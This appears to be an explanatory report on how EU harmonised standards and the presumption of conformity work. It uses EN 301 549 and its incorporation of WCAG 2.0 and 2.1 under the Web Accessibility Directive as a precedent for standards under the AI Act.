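# EN 301 549 as a precedent for harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

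## What is a harmonised standard, and what does the presumption of conformity give?

EN 301 549 is the European standard for making digital products and services accessible to people with disabilities. Many of its requirements for websites come from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a voluntary text by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), an international membership body that develops web standards. The EU never enacted the guidelines as law. Instead, under a 2016 directive on public bodies' websites and apps, authorities presume that a site complies if it meets the relevant clauses of EN 301 549.

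The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the same legal device for high-risk AI systems, which are those in the uses and product categories covered by the requirements in its Chapter III. On 14 October 2026, the European Commission published the reference of the first AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in the EU's Official Journal. The accessibility case is several years older, so it provides evidence of how the device works once organisations depend on it.

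A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards organisation drafts at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once its reference is published in the Official Journal, the standard gives a presumption of conformity, under which anyone who meets the standard counts as meeting the legal requirements it covers, unless someone shows otherwise.

### The New Approach of 1985

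The European Community used to write technical detail into directives, product by product. In the Council of the European Communities' *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985), ministers set out to end this practice. Directives would contain only "essential requirements", general obligations on safety or some other public interest, and standards bodies would write the technical specifications. The specifications would stay voluntary, but national authorities would have to presume that a product made to them met the essential requirements. A producer who did not follow the standards would have to prove conformity by other means.

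An essential requirement specifies a result to achieve or a hazard to address but leaves the technical solution open, according to the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022). This appeals to legislators because they don't have to amend the law each time the technology changes. The Blue Guide is not binding, but *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), from the accountancy institute ICAEW, treats it as key to interpreting the rules.

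In 1985, ministers wanted essential requirements to be precise enough for authorities to enforce and for certification bodies to apply "straight away", even where no standard existed. The Commission repeats this in its guide. In principle, a law with such requirements works without any standard, and a standard makes it easier to comply with.

The 1985 resolution concerned goods. Since 2012 harmonised standards can support EU laws on services as well.

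### From request to citation

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) sets the rules now in force. It recognises three European standardisation organisations, all of them private bodies: CEN, which covers most sectors; CENELEC, which covers electrotechnical matters; and ETSI, which covers telecommunications. The members of CEN and CENELEC are the national standardisation bodies.

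Under Article 10, the Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, which older documents call a mandate. In it, the Commission sets a deadline and specifies what the standard must contain. Before issuing the request, the Commission consults the standards organisations and the EU-funded groups that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests, and submits the request to a committee of member-state representatives. The organisation that receives the request has one month to accept or refuse it. Since a 2022 amendment, only representatives of the national standardisation bodies may make that decision or decide whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the standard.

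A technical committee of experts drafts the standard under the organisation's internal rules and must work by consensus. For the AI Act this is JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, which experts join through their national bodies. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers without a vote. During an inquiry into AI standards, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that these officials advise on the law and spot problems early, but do not draft. Any interested party can comment on the draft in a public enquiry, and the national bodies then vote. If they adopt the standard, each must publish the identical text as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

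At this stage the standard has no legal effect. The definition of "harmonised standard" in Regulation 1025/2012 requires a request from the Commission but not publication in the Official Journal, so a standard can meet the definition without giving a presumption of conformity. To know whether it gives one, a firm has to check whether the Journal has published the standard's reference.

Before publishing that reference the Commission assesses the text, together with the standards organisation, against its original request. It has a checklist for this, which it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, for instance, and tests should be reproducible. Requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, and should not concern the competence or resources of the firm that makes it. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims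 to cover, the Commission must publish its reference "without delay". But publication is not automatic: the Commission can refuse, or it can publish the reference with restrictions that exclude part of the standard from the presumption. The act of publication is the citation, and it sets the date from which the presumption runs. (The Court of Justice has held that standards with this legal effect form part of EU law.)

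Article 11 allows a member state or the European Parliament to make a formal objection if it considers that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover. It must give the Commission detailed reasons, and it can object before the standard is cited or at any time afterwards. The Commission consults a committee or sector experts and then decides whether to publish, restrict, keep or withdraw the reference. Companies and campaign groups cannot object themselves, so they must persuade a government or the Parliament to do so. Article 11 does not apply to laws that have their own objection procedure.

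The Commission controls the reference to a standard in the Official Journal, and through it the standard's legal effect. Only CEN, CENELEC or ETSI can revise or withdraw the standard itself, even after a successful objection.

### What the presumption does

In its questions and answers on AI standards, the European Commission says the presumption moves the burden of proof to public authorities, which must disprove conformity. A firm must show that it applied the cited standard, but not that the standard's technical solution is good enough, because the Commission already accepted that solution by citing the standard.

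The scope of the presumption depends on a correspondence table, usually in an annex, which matches the standard's clauses to provisions of the law. CEN and CENELEC generally call this annex Annex ZA, and in EN 301 549 it is Annex A. A standard need not cover every essential requirement, and it may contain clauses on matters that no law regulates. The presumption applies only to the legal provisions in the table, and only to the extent that the clauses cover them. A firm that applies only some of the relevant clauses gets the presumption, at most, for what those clauses cover.

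The standard does not replace the law either. Where a law is about risk, the manufacturer must first assess all the risks of its product, even if it intends to follow a cited standard in full, because the drafters may not have thought of every hazard. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, warns users in *Presumption of conformity* that a standard may leave out something important even though the Official Journal lists it.

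Authorities can rebut the presumption. Under the model clause of 1985, a member state that finds a product dangerous must take it off the market or restrict it, whatever paperwork comes with it. The state then reports whether the product failed the requirements, the maker applied the standard wrongly, or the standard itself was flawed. If a state justifiably acts against a product that did comply with the standard, the European Commission has to open an objection against the standard. The Commission wrote in its reply to the Ombudsman that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant", which is too strong if it suggests that nobody can contest the result.

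A standard stops giving the presumption once the Commission withdraws its reference. When a standards organisation revises a standard, the Commission cites the new version and sets a date for withdrawing the old reference. Until that date, both versions normally give the presumption, so that firms have time to adapt. The Commission can shorten or drop this overlap for safety or other reasons. Withdrawal does not by itself make a product unlawful, and certificates already issued by independent assessors usually stay valid until they expire. But the old version no longer gives a presumption for new assessments, so a firm that still uses it has to show that its product meets the legal requirements.

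Using the standard remains voluntary. The European Commission's *Harmonised standards*, a web page that lists the cited standards law by law, states that firms may choose another technical solution. Firms that do so face a disadvantage, however, as the following example shows.

### A shredder with the standard and without it

Imagine a garden shredder. Suppose that the law that applies to it requires, among other things, that users cannot touch the moving blades and that the machine makes no more noise than is unavoidable. Suppose also that a cited standard contains a clause on blades. The feed chute must keep a test arm of a given length away from them, and they must stop within two seconds after the lid opens. The correspondence table links this clause to the requirement on blades. It has no entry for noise. (The machine, the law and the figures are all invented.)

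A manufacturer that follows the clause measures the chute, times the blades and files the results. It does not have to explain why two seconds is short enough. An inspector who doubts the machine has to show either that the measurements are wrong or that the blades can injure someone despite them. In the second case, the clause itself comes into question. The manufacturer has no presumption of conformity on noise and must make its own case. The same is true if it adds a phone app that can start the motor from inside the house. The people who wrote the standard never considered that hazard, so the manufacturer has to identify it in its own risk assessment.

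Suppose a rival builds a wide, open chute and fits an optical sensor to stop the blades when a hand comes near. The law permits this, and the design may well be safer. But the rival has to show in its technical file that the sensor gives the protection the law requires, including how fast a hand moves, how soon the blades stop, and what happens when dust covers the lens. For such cases, the Commission suggests a more thorough risk assessment or a gap analysis. It also allows the use of national, international or in-house specifications as support, but none of these gives a presumption of conformity. If the inspector finds the argument weak, the rival has to supply a better one.

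Under some EU laws, including those on toys and radio equipment, a manufacturer that follows the cited standards may be able to assess its own product where it would otherwise need an outside assessor. The standards are legally voluntary, but a small firm with no laboratory or lawyers may find it too expensive not to follow them.

### Certification and CE marking

A manufacturer does not, as a rule, need a certificate to benefit from the presumption of conformity, though people often confuse the two. If the shredder's maker pays a laboratory to certify the machine against the whole standard, the certificate attests that the machine meets every clause, including those on matters outside the law. To get the presumption, the maker only has to apply the clauses that correspond to legal requirements. It must actually follow them, because naming the standard in a declaration of conformity without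 doing so has no effect. A certificate against a standard that the Commission has not cited may impress customers, but it gives no presumption.

The CE marking is separate from the presumption of conformity. By putting it on a product, the manufacturer declares that the product meets all the EU laws that require the marking. Both shredders need it, the one with the standard chute and the one with the sensor. The UK government guidance *Using harmonised standards to place CE marked products on the market* says that, now the UK has left the EU, firms may sell CE-marked goods in Great Britain, but following harmonised standards gives those goods no presumption of conformity with UK regulations. The EU directive on the accessibility of public-sector websites provides a presumption of conformity but has no CE marking.

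### How a text by W3C or ISO gets in

In Regulation 1025/2012, "standard" covers only texts from recognised bodies. These are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the three European organisations and the national bodies. W3C is not among them, so its publications are not standards under the Regulation. Article 13 lets the Commission identify information technology specifications from other groups if they meet conditions on openness, consensus and transparency, and public buyers may then refer to them in their tenders. This is a procurement rule and gives no presumption of conformity with any other law.

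Although ISO is a recognised body, following an ISO standard does not give a firm the presumption of conformity either. This is partly because the European version may contain technical changes that bring it into line with EU law, and partly because the ISO version lacks a correspondence table showing which clause covers which legal requirement.

A standard written outside the European system can give a presumption of conformity if it is adopted as a European standard. Under the Vienna Agreement, CEN can adopt an ISO standard in full. The adopted standard still needs a Commission request, a correspondence table and a citation in the Official Journal. Adoption suits cases where the international standard and the European law have the same aim. Where their aims differ, the committee has to write a different standard, as happened when the Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard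 on AI management systems, unsuitable for the AI Act.

The alternative is to copy the content into a European standard, as EN 301 549 does with WCAG. Version 3.2.1, which still gave the presumption of conformity in early December 2026, contains the WCAG 2.1 requirements and others that W3C did not write. According to the help site web-directive.eu, a public body's website that meets every criterion of WCAG 2.1 but nothing more does not qualify for the presumption. W3C adopted WCAG 2.2 in October 2023, but its additions matter under the directive only if they appear in Annex A of a new harmonised version of EN 301 549. Copying prevents W3C from changing European obligations on its own, but it also delays the effect of each update to the guidelines.

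These routes may widen under a regulation that the Commission proposed on 6 October 2026 to replace the one of 2012. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the aim is to cut the average time for making a standard from six years to four. The proposal would set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission may use common specifications, which are technical rules that serve as a fallback when standards are not ready. It would also allow wider use of outside specifications and let other standards developers contribute. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group with a long-standing interest in open source and standards policy, and expects open-source communities to benefit. In Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on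 the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (3 December 2026), three associations of small firms supported the objectives but called for stronger representation. By then, the Parliament and the Council had not yet adopted the proposal, and a W3C text still needed CEN, CENELEC or ETSI to incorporate it into a harmonised standard.

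## How did WCAG 2.0 become part of a European standard?

CEN, CENELEC and ETSI adopted EN 301 549 in January 2014, and its chapter on websites consisted of WCAG 2.0 requirements. The Commission had asked for the standard in December 2005, three years before W3C finished WCAG 2.0, so that public authorities could use it when they bought technology. The Web Accessibility Directive, which later attached a presumption of conformity to the standard, dates from 2016.

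### The structure of WCAG 2.0

W3C published WCAG 2.0 on 11 December 2008 as the successor to a first version from 1999. W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.0* (2008) starts from four principles. Users must be able to perceive the content, operate the interface and understand both. The content must also be robust, which means that different browsers and assistive technologies can interpret it reliably. (A screen reader, which reads a page aloud to a blind user, is an assistive technology.)

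WCAG 2.0 has 12 guidelines under these principles, such as "Make all functionality available from a keyboard." The guidelines are goals, and W3C states that they are not testable. Each guideline therefore has success criteria, which are statements that a tester can judge true or false for a given page. W3C made the criteria testable so that people could use WCAG in purchasing, regulation and contracts.

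Each success criterion has a grade of A, AA or AAA. A page conforms at level AA if it satisfies all 38 criteria graded A or AA. W3C advises against requiring AAA for entire sites, because some content cannot satisfy all the AAA criteria. It also warns that even a page that conforms at level AAA will not be accessible to everyone, particularly to some people with cognitive, language or learning disabilities.

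Other rules prevent a site from conforming only in part. Every part of a page must conform, and if a purchase takes five pages, all five must conform, from choosing the product to paying for it. A page may only rely on technology that works with the assistive tools people have. However, a page fails a criterion only if the criterion is false of it, so a page without video satisfies the criterion on captions.

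W3C expected testing to involve a combination of automated checks and human evaluation. Criterion 1.1.1, for example, requires an image to have a text alternative that serves "the equivalent purpose". Software can detect whether the text exists, but a person has to judge whether it serves the same purpose as the image. Still, W3C (2008) said that developers could test version 2.0 more precisely and would also have more flexibility. The criteria allow this flexibility because they don't specify particular technologies. W3C gives advice on how to satisfy them in a given programming language in separate documents, which it can update without changing the criteria.

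### One criterion worked through

Criterion 1.4.3, at level AA, is about whether people with limited vision can make out text against its background. It requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1. For large text, meaning at least 18 point or 14 point bold, 3:1 is enough. Logos and pure decoration are exempt. The formula for the ratio is

(L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

where L1 is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker one. Relative luminance is a measure of brightness that runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black text on white therefore has a ratio of 1.05 / 0.05, or 21:1, which is the maximum.

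To find the luminance of a colour, a tester takes its red, green and blue values, which run from 0 to 255 on the web, and divides each by 255. The next step converts each result c into ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4, except that very dark values (c of 0.03928 or less) are simply divided by 12.92. The luminance is then a weighted sum of the three converted values:

L = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

In a grey, the three values are equal. Since the weights add up to 1, the luminance of a grey is the converted value.

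The grey that web developers write as #767676 has red, green and blue values of 118. Dividing 118 by 255 gives 0.4627, which converts to a luminance of 0.1812. On a white background, the contrast ratio is 1.05 / 0.2312, or about 4.54, so text in this grey passes. The next lighter grey, #777777, has values of 119 and a luminance of 0.1845. Its ratio is 1.05 / 0.2345, or about 4.48, so it fails.

Few readers could tell these two greys apart, so the limit is somewhat arbitrary at the margin. But two testers who measure the same colours will get the same answer, and a developer can calculate it before the page goes online. Testers must still judge some things, such as whether a faint word in the background is decoration.

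### What the Commission asked for in 2005

The stated aim of the European Commission's *Standardisation Mandate to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI* (M/376, 2005) was to "harmonise and facilitate" the public procurement of accessible information and communication technology (ICT). The Commission counted about 90 million older and disabled people in the EU, a fifth of the population, and complained that the market had not reacted enough to earlier policies. Public purchasing was worth €1,500 billion, or 16% of GDP, in the 15 countries that made up the EU before 2004. If public buyers asked for accessible products, manufacturers would have a reason to make them. Several member states were already writing accessibility rules, and common requirements would spare suppliers from meeting a different set in each country.

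The mandate did not provide for a presumption of conformity, because there was no suitable law for the standard to support. The EU's 2004 procurement directives contained no list of accessibility requirements for products, but they allowed a public buyer to write accessibility into a tender, either as a technical specification that every bid must meet or as a criterion for choosing between bids. The standard would supply the wording, and a supplier would have to meet the standard because the contract required it.

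The Commission divided the work into two phases. In Phase I, the standards organisations were to write two reports. The first was to list the ICT products that authorities usually buy, the existing accessibility requirements for them in Europe and elsewhere, and the gaps in those requirements. The second was to analyse ways of checking conformity, from a supplier's own declaration to third-party certification. Both were due within 12 months of the organisations accepting the mandate.

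Phase II could start once the Commission had agreed to the results of Phase I. Its five products were a European standard, a list of the technical specifications that satisfied it, guidelines on award criteria, support material for buyers, and an online toolkit with text ready to paste into a tender. The standard was due 18 months after the phase began. The Commission also asked the organisations to make the results available for free as far as possible.

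In the mandate, the Commission wrote that there was already "broad consensus" on W3C's work on web accessibility, whereas in other areas of ICT "consensus about requirements for accessibility needs to be built". It told the standards organisations to cooperate closely with W3C and with disability and consumer organisations.

According to CEN-CENELEC, a joint working group of the three organisations, called eAccessibility, managed the project with funding from the Commission and the European Free Trade Association. The group produced the standard with ETSI's technical committee on human factors. The European Disability Forum, which represents disabled people's organisations, says in a manual on the standard that it took part from 2005 until the work ended in February 2014, and calls the standard the most important result of that work.

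Under the Commission's deadlines, the standard would have been ready in about 2008 if acceptance and approval had been prompt, but the organisations did not adopt it until 27 January 2014. The delay was useful in one respect, because a standard finished on time would probably have come out just before WCAG 2.0 and would have had to be based on the 1999 guidelines or an unfinished draft of the new ones.

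### How the standard took over the text

CEN, CENELEC and ETSI jointly published the standard's first version, V1.1.1, as *Accessibility requirements suitable for public procurement of ICT products and services* (ETSI, 2014). As its title suggests, it was meant mainly for public buyers and the manufacturers who sell to them. In ETSI's *New European Standard on accessibility requirements for public procurement of ICT products* (2014), the three organisations announced it as the first European standard for accessible ICT.

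Clause 9, which covers the web, incorporates WCAG 2.0 by reference. It has 38 short subclauses, one for each level A and AA criterion. Clause 9.2.12, for instance, requires a web page to satisfy WCAG 2.0 success criterion 1.4.3, but does not mention luminance or the 4.5:1 contrast ratio. A further subclause adds W3C's conformance requirements, such as those on whole pages and complete processes. According to the standard, a web page that conforms to WCAG 2.0 at level AA meets all the requirements of clause 9, so the clause neither adds to W3C's requirements for web pages nor removes any.

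The organisations attached a PDF copy of WCAG 2.0 to the standard as Annex A, under W3C's copyright and licence, so that readers would not have to look up each criterion. The annex was informative, so it contained no requirements of its own. WCAG 2.0 was binding through its entry in the list of references, which gives the date of the edition. Under the standard's rules, a dated reference covers only that edition, so a later version of WCAG could not change what EN 301 549 required.

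The same entry also lists WCAG 2.0 as ISO/IEC 40500:2012. ISO and IEC had adopted the W3C text unchanged as an international standard in 2012. EU law recognises ISO and IEC but not W3C, so their adoption addressed the possible objection that WCAG was only a consortium's work.

The next major revision, V2.1.2 of August 2018, dropped the attachment. ETSI (2018) instead linked each web clause directly to the criterion on W3C's website, using WCAG 2.1, an extended edition of WCAG 2.0. The clause numbers now follow W3C's, so contrast moved from 9.2.12 to 9.1.4.3, and empty clauses marked "void" keep the numbering aligned. The AAA criteria appear only in an annex, partly to keep the main text consistent with other procurement standards.

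In a statement that the accessibility initiative G3ict republished, W3C's representative on the drafting team said that referring to WCAG directly made the standard simpler, avoided duplicating the WCAG text, and made translations of WCAG more useful (*European standard EN 301 549 for ICT Updated to Adopt WCAG 2.1*, 2018). Annex A, which had held the copy of WCAG, now contained a table linking the standard's clauses to the Web Accessibility Directive. The 2014 version had no such table because it had no such directive to support.

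The representative also admitted that alignment had been "at risk", because W3C was still working on WCAG 2.1 while the European team was writing its own text. ISO had not adopted WCAG 2.1, but the European organisations referred to it anyway. The ISO status of WCAG 2.0 may have helped in 2014, but it was not a condition for referring to WCAG in the European standard.

### From web pages to documents and software

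The mandate covered all the ICT that authorities buy, including word processors, PDF files and ticket machines. W3C had written WCAG for web pages, which people open in a browser and can usually use with their own assistive tools. To apply the criteria to other ICT, someone had to work out what "web page" should mean for a spreadsheet or a desktop program.

A W3C task force worked out how each WCAG 2.0 criterion applies to non-web documents and software. Korn, Martínez Normand and colleagues (2013), in *Guidance on Applying WCAG 2.0 to Non-Web Information and Communications Technologies (WCAG2ICT)*, found that 26 of the 38 criteria contain no web terms and apply as written. Another eight apply once the reader replaces a phrase such as "web page" with "document" or "software". The last four concern sets of web pages, for example by requiring consistent navigation across a site. For these,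 the task force had to define a "set of documents" and a "set of software programs", and it noted that such sets of software appear to be extremely rare. The guidance is a Working Group Note, which interprets WCAG and sets no requirements.

The European organisations turned this interpretation into requirements in clauses 10 and 11 of V1.1.1, which reprint the criteria in full for documents and software. A note under each criterion lists any change from W3C's wording. The contrast criterion for documents is unchanged, but in the criterion on sound that starts automatically, "on a Web page" became "in a document". The organisations departed from the guidance by leaving out the four criteria on sets in both clauses and, for software, the criteria on page titles and on marking passages in another language. For documents, they added two requirements of their own, on the position of captions and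 the timing of audio description.

Closed functionality, as the standard calls it, was a harder problem. A blind person can run a screen reader on a laptop but cannot install one on a ticket machine. Even if the machine's software attaches a text alternative to each icon, as criterion 1.1.1 requires, no program can read it aloud. Korn and colleagues identified the criteria that fail in this way, but their terms of reference did not allow them to propose substitutes.

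EN 301 549 substitutes its own requirements for some of those in WCAG. Where a machine is closed to screen readers, it must provide the information as speech. Where users cannot enlarge the text, its size must suit the viewing distance. The height of a capital H must span an angle of at least 0.7 degrees, calculated as 180 × H / (π × D), where H is the height of the letter and D is the viewing distance. At half a metre, the letter must be at least 6.1 mm high. This requirement is as easy to measure as WCAG's contrast ratio.

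### What the standard added

Large parts of EN 301 549 do not come from WCAG. Clause 4 lists 11 "functional performance statements", which describe what users need without prescribing how to provide it. One is that some users need at least one way to operate a product without vision. Others concern hearing, speech, strength, reach, cognition, seizures and privacy. A table in an annex shows which detailed requirements serve which need. Contrast, for instance, mainly serves people with limited vision and people who do not perceive colour, and partly supports people with limited cognition.

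The functional statements resemble essential requirements, but V1.1.1 does not use them as a separate test. A product that meets the applicable requirements in clauses 5 to 13 counts as consistent with the needs in clause 4.

The detailed clauses then cover the other things that an authority might buy:

- **Communication and video:** Equipment for voice calls must also offer real-time text, which reaches the other person as it is typed. Video players must be able to show captions and keep them synchronised with the picture.
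- **Hardware:** If a control takes more than 22.2 newtons of force, there must be an alternative that takes less. On a numeric keypad, the five key must feel different from the others.
- **Documentation and support:** Manuals must explain the product's accessibility features and must themselves be available in an accessible format. Help desks must accommodate the communication needs of disabled callers or refer them to someone who can.
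- **Relay services:** A text relay service, for example, must convert between text and speech so that a deaf person can talk to someone on an ordinary phone.

Annex C sets out how to check each requirement. The organisations wanted a text "free from subjective elements", with tests that give the same result whoever carries them out, because buyers would use it to accept or reject products. Companion reports published in 2014 advised on award criteria and conformity assessment. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Revised TR 101551*, the Commission and EFTA have since funded revisions of both reports, as later accessibility laws made procurement more demanding.

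### Section 508 and the wish for a common text

The United States used public purchasing to promote accessibility before the EU did. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, as amended in 1998, requires federal agencies to buy and use accessible technology. In M/376, the Commission specified that the European inventory had to include at least the products covered by Section 508 and those in a Canadian procurement toolkit. It also noted that stakeholders "strongly agree" on harmonising requirements around the world. Companies that sold to governments on both sides of the Atlantic would otherwise have had to design and test for two different sets of rules.

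The idea of using WCAG beyond the web came from the U.S. Access Board, the federal agency that writes the Section 508 standards, which was revising them while the Europeans were working on theirs. In a draft reply to a critical comment, W3C explained that it had not started the practice. The Access Board had noticed that an advisory committee's recommendations for documents and software closely paralleled WCAG 2.0, and had proposed using WCAG itself. The drafts under M/376 were "following the US lead". W3C set up its task force so that those already planning to use the criteria beyond the web would interpret them the same way.

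The US Access Board issued its revised Section 508 rules in January 2017, three years after EN 301 549. Both texts used the 2013 guidance. The current edition, W3C's *Guidance on Applying WCAG 2 to Non-Web Information and Communications Technologies (WCAG2ICT)*, lists the European standard and Section 508 as examples of rules that relied on it. The American rules incorporate WCAG 2.0 by reference, much as clause 9 of the European standard does.

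The European and American requirements shared WCAG 2.0 as a core but differed elsewhere. The two sides drafted their requirements for hardware and telephony separately, although V1.1.1 lists American accessibility standards for buildings among its references and gives many of its dimensions in inches as well as millimetres. When V2.1.2 appeared in 2018, closer alignment with the United States was still a goal for the next version. By then the European text had moved to WCAG 2.1 and the American one had not. W3C had designed WCAG 2.1 so that any page that conforms to it also conforms to WCAG 2.0, so a website built to the European version also met the American web criteria.

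Other countries have since taken up the European text, including India, Kenya and Australia, according to W3C. Canada's toolkit had been one of the starting points in 2005, and Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessibility requirements for ICT products and services* (2024) is an identical adoption of the 2021 edition of EN 301 549. W3C has also updated the guidance on documents and software, which now covers WCAG 2.1 and 2.2, according to the U.S. Access Board's *WCAG2ICT Published as W3C Group Note* (2024).

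### Why WCAG was easy to absorb

The contents of the European standard give some idea of how much work WCAG saved. The web clause needed little more than a list of references. For documents and software, the authors needed W3C's guidance, which appeared less than five months before they adopted the standard. Even with that guidance, they had to rewrite or drop some criteria. For ticket machines, telephones and help desks, they had to assemble requirements from many sources or write new ones.

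One reason is that WCAG 2.0 was finished. W3C described it as a stable document that others could cite, and said that comments on it could lead only to corrections or to changes in future versions. A European standard that refers to a text still in progress has no fixed content. This was nearly a problem for the 2018 version of EN 301 549. W3C's representative on the drafting team wrote afterwards that the alignment with WCAG 2.1 was possible only because W3C's working group delivered the new guidelines on schedule.

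The form of WCAG 2.0 also suited the Commission, which wanted requirements that a procurement officer could paste into a tender and a supplier could test. W3C had already divided accessibility into numbered success criteria, each with a level, and had written them with purchasing and regulation in mind. The European drafters could adopt level AA as an existing compromise between what users need and what websites can reasonably do, without negotiating each threshold again.

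WCAG was also free to read, and W3C's licence allowed the standards organisations to distribute a copy with the standard. This suited the Commission's request for free deliverables. If W3C had sold its guidelines, a standard that consisted of references to them would have been of little use to a small town hall or web design firm that had not bought a copy.

Finally, governments already accepted W3C's work. Under the EU's eEurope 2002 action plan, member states had agreed to apply the first version of the guidelines to public websites, and the Access Board was planning to use the second. The consensus the Commission described in 2005 concerned W3C's earlier work, since WCAG 2.0 did not yet exist, but it meant that few people in the European committees had a reason to propose a rival text. W3C also let outsiders comment on its drafts, which probably helped.

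WCAG 2.0 had all of these advantages at once, so the case cannot show how much each one contributed. They were not enough, however, when the standard moved beyond web pages. EN 301 549 applied WCAG 2.0 to web pages with 38 references. The text was just as stable, free and widely accepted when it came to ticket machines, but several of its criteria did not work there because W3C had written them for users who bring their own assistive technology.

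## When did meeting EN 301 549 become a legal presumption?

In its first years, EN 301 549 bound a supplier only if a public buyer wrote it into a contract. *Directive (EU) 2016/2102 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Web Accessibility Directive, gave it a wider legal effect. Parliament and the Council gave WCAG 2.0 its presumption of conformity themselves, by naming V1.1.2 of the standard in the directive. The first version that the Commission cited, in December 2018, already contained WCAG 2.1. The legal texts therefore support only part of the common summary, which is that the Commission ordered a standard, the standards organisations put WCAG 2.0 into it, and the result became law once the Commission cited it.

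### What the directive requires

Article 4, a single sentence, requires member states to ensure that public sector bodies make their websites and mobile apps more accessible "by making them perceivable, operable, understandable and robust". These are the four principles of WCAG, although Article 4 does not mention W3C or its guidelines. It contains no contrast ratio or other figure, so a web manager could not tell from it alone whether pale grey text was acceptable.

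The legislators adopted the directive as an internal market measure. Several member states already had rules based on what the preamble calls "internationally used guidelines", but they used different versions or levels, and some had added their own technical differences. So a small web design firm that wanted customers abroad had to learn another country's rules first.

The directive applies to the state, regional and local authorities, and other bodies governed by public law. It doesn't cover public broadcasters or some kinds of content, including live video, archives, and most office documents published before 23 September 2018. For live video, the law requires less than WCAG, which has a level AA criterion on captions.

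Because this is a directive, a town council's duties come from national law, which member states had until 23 September 2018 to pass. The duties applied from 23 September 2019 to websites published since the 2018 deadline, from 23 September 2020 to older websites, and from 23 June 2021 to apps. Member states may set stricter requirements than the directive.

### The fallback for websites

Article 6(1) gives the presumption of conformity to websites and apps that meet a cited harmonised standard. No such standard existed when the legislators adopted the directive in October 2016, and the Commission did not request one until the following April.

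Under Article 6(3), until the Journal published a reference, a website had the presumption if it met "the relevant requirements" of EN 301 549 V1.1.2 (April 2015). The preamble identifies these as clauses 9 (web pages), 10 (documents) and 11 (software). In V1.1.2, as in the first edition, ETSI treated any web page that conformed to WCAG 2.0 at level AA as meeting clause 9. A public body whose site consisted only of web pages could therefore get the presumption by conforming to WCAG 2.0 at that level alone.

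WCAG 2.0 got its presumption directly from the legislature. The Commission never cited V1.1.2 under the directive. The directive defines "European standard" and "harmonised standard" separately and uses only the first term for V1.1.2.

Naming a dated edition in legislation comes close to the practice that ministers set out to end in 1985. To keep the reference current, the legislators added Article 6(4), which allowed the Commission to replace V1.1.2 with a later version and gave Parliament and the Council two months to object. The later version had to ensure at least the same level of accessibility as V1.1.2. Article 6(1) sets no such minimum for harmonised standards, which instead have to pass the Commission's assessment and can face a formal objection.

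Member states had to have the fallback in national law by 23 September 2018, and it stopped applying on 21 December 2018, when the Commission cited V2.1.2. It therefore applied for about three months, or longer in countries that passed their laws early. The directive's first duties started nine months after the fallback lapsed, so unless a country set earlier dates, no public body ever had to defend its website with a presumption based on WCAG 2.0.

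Until a standard was cited, public bodies could build to the relevant clauses of V1.1.2, which the preamble calls the "minimum means" of putting the four principles into practice. Suppose a town rebuilt its site this way in 2017. By September 2020, when its duty began, the cited standard also contained the 12 criteria that WCAG 2.1 adds at levels A and AA. If the site met only WCAG 2.0, the town could not claim the presumption in full. Under one of the added criteria, users who can zoom a map by pinching it with two fingers must also be able to zoom with a single tap or click, unless the gesture is essential.

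### The fallback for mobile apps

There was an extra step for apps. If no harmonised standard had been cited, the Commission was to adopt technical specifications, and an app that met them would be presumed to comply. Meeting V1.1.2 gave an app that presumption only if there were no such specifications either.

The likely reason is that V1.1.2 contained little about phones. It covered apps in its general chapter on software, and the legislators wanted specifications that would "further detail" the standard for mobile applications and take account of how mobile devices differ. The Commission had to adopt the first specifications by 23 December 2018, unless it had cited a harmonised standard by then. Two days before that deadline, it cited V2.1.2, which covers both apps and websites, so it never had to write separate specifications. The duties for apps started in June 2021, which gave app developers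 two and a half years to work with the cited standard.

### The second request and the first citation

The Commission issued its second request, M/554, on 27 April 2017. It asked CEN, CENELEC and ETSI for one or more harmonised standards based on V1.1.2, with any further provisions needed to support Article 4 (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/2048*, 2018). The organisations were thus revising a text that the legislators had already accepted.

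The changes in V2.1.2 were small. Its foreword lists the adjustments needed for a harmonised standard, new requirements for mobile apps, the update to WCAG 2.1, a revised clause on sound quality in voice calls, and corrections of errors (ETSI, 2018). It describes the standard as "one voluntary means of conforming" to the directive.

The organisations adopted V2.1.2 on 24 August 2018, 16 months after the request. The first edition had taken more than eight years from the 2005 mandate. Although the organisations now had a finished text to start from, DIGITALEUROPE (2019), a trade association for the digital industry, called it "extremely challenging" to have the standard ready by the deadline for national laws. V2.1.2 still lists WCAG 2.1 as a "Proposed Recommendation", the last stage before final approval, although W3C had approved it in June 2018.

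The Commission then assessed the standard together with the three organisations, found that it met the request, and published its reference on 21 December 2018, the day the presumption began. This was the first time EN 301 549 went through the whole procedure of request, drafting, assessment and citation.

### What remains of the usual account

M/376 led to the versions of EN 301 549 with WCAG 2.0, and M/554 led to the first harmonised version, which already contained WCAG 2.1. The usual account treats these two requests as one. Parliament and the Council gave WCAG 2.0 its legal presumption after the first request and before the second.

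The difference is small for a web manager, because under the directive's timetable V2.1.2 or a later version was already the cited standard when any site first had to comply. The usual account therefore fairly describes how the system worked once the duties began.

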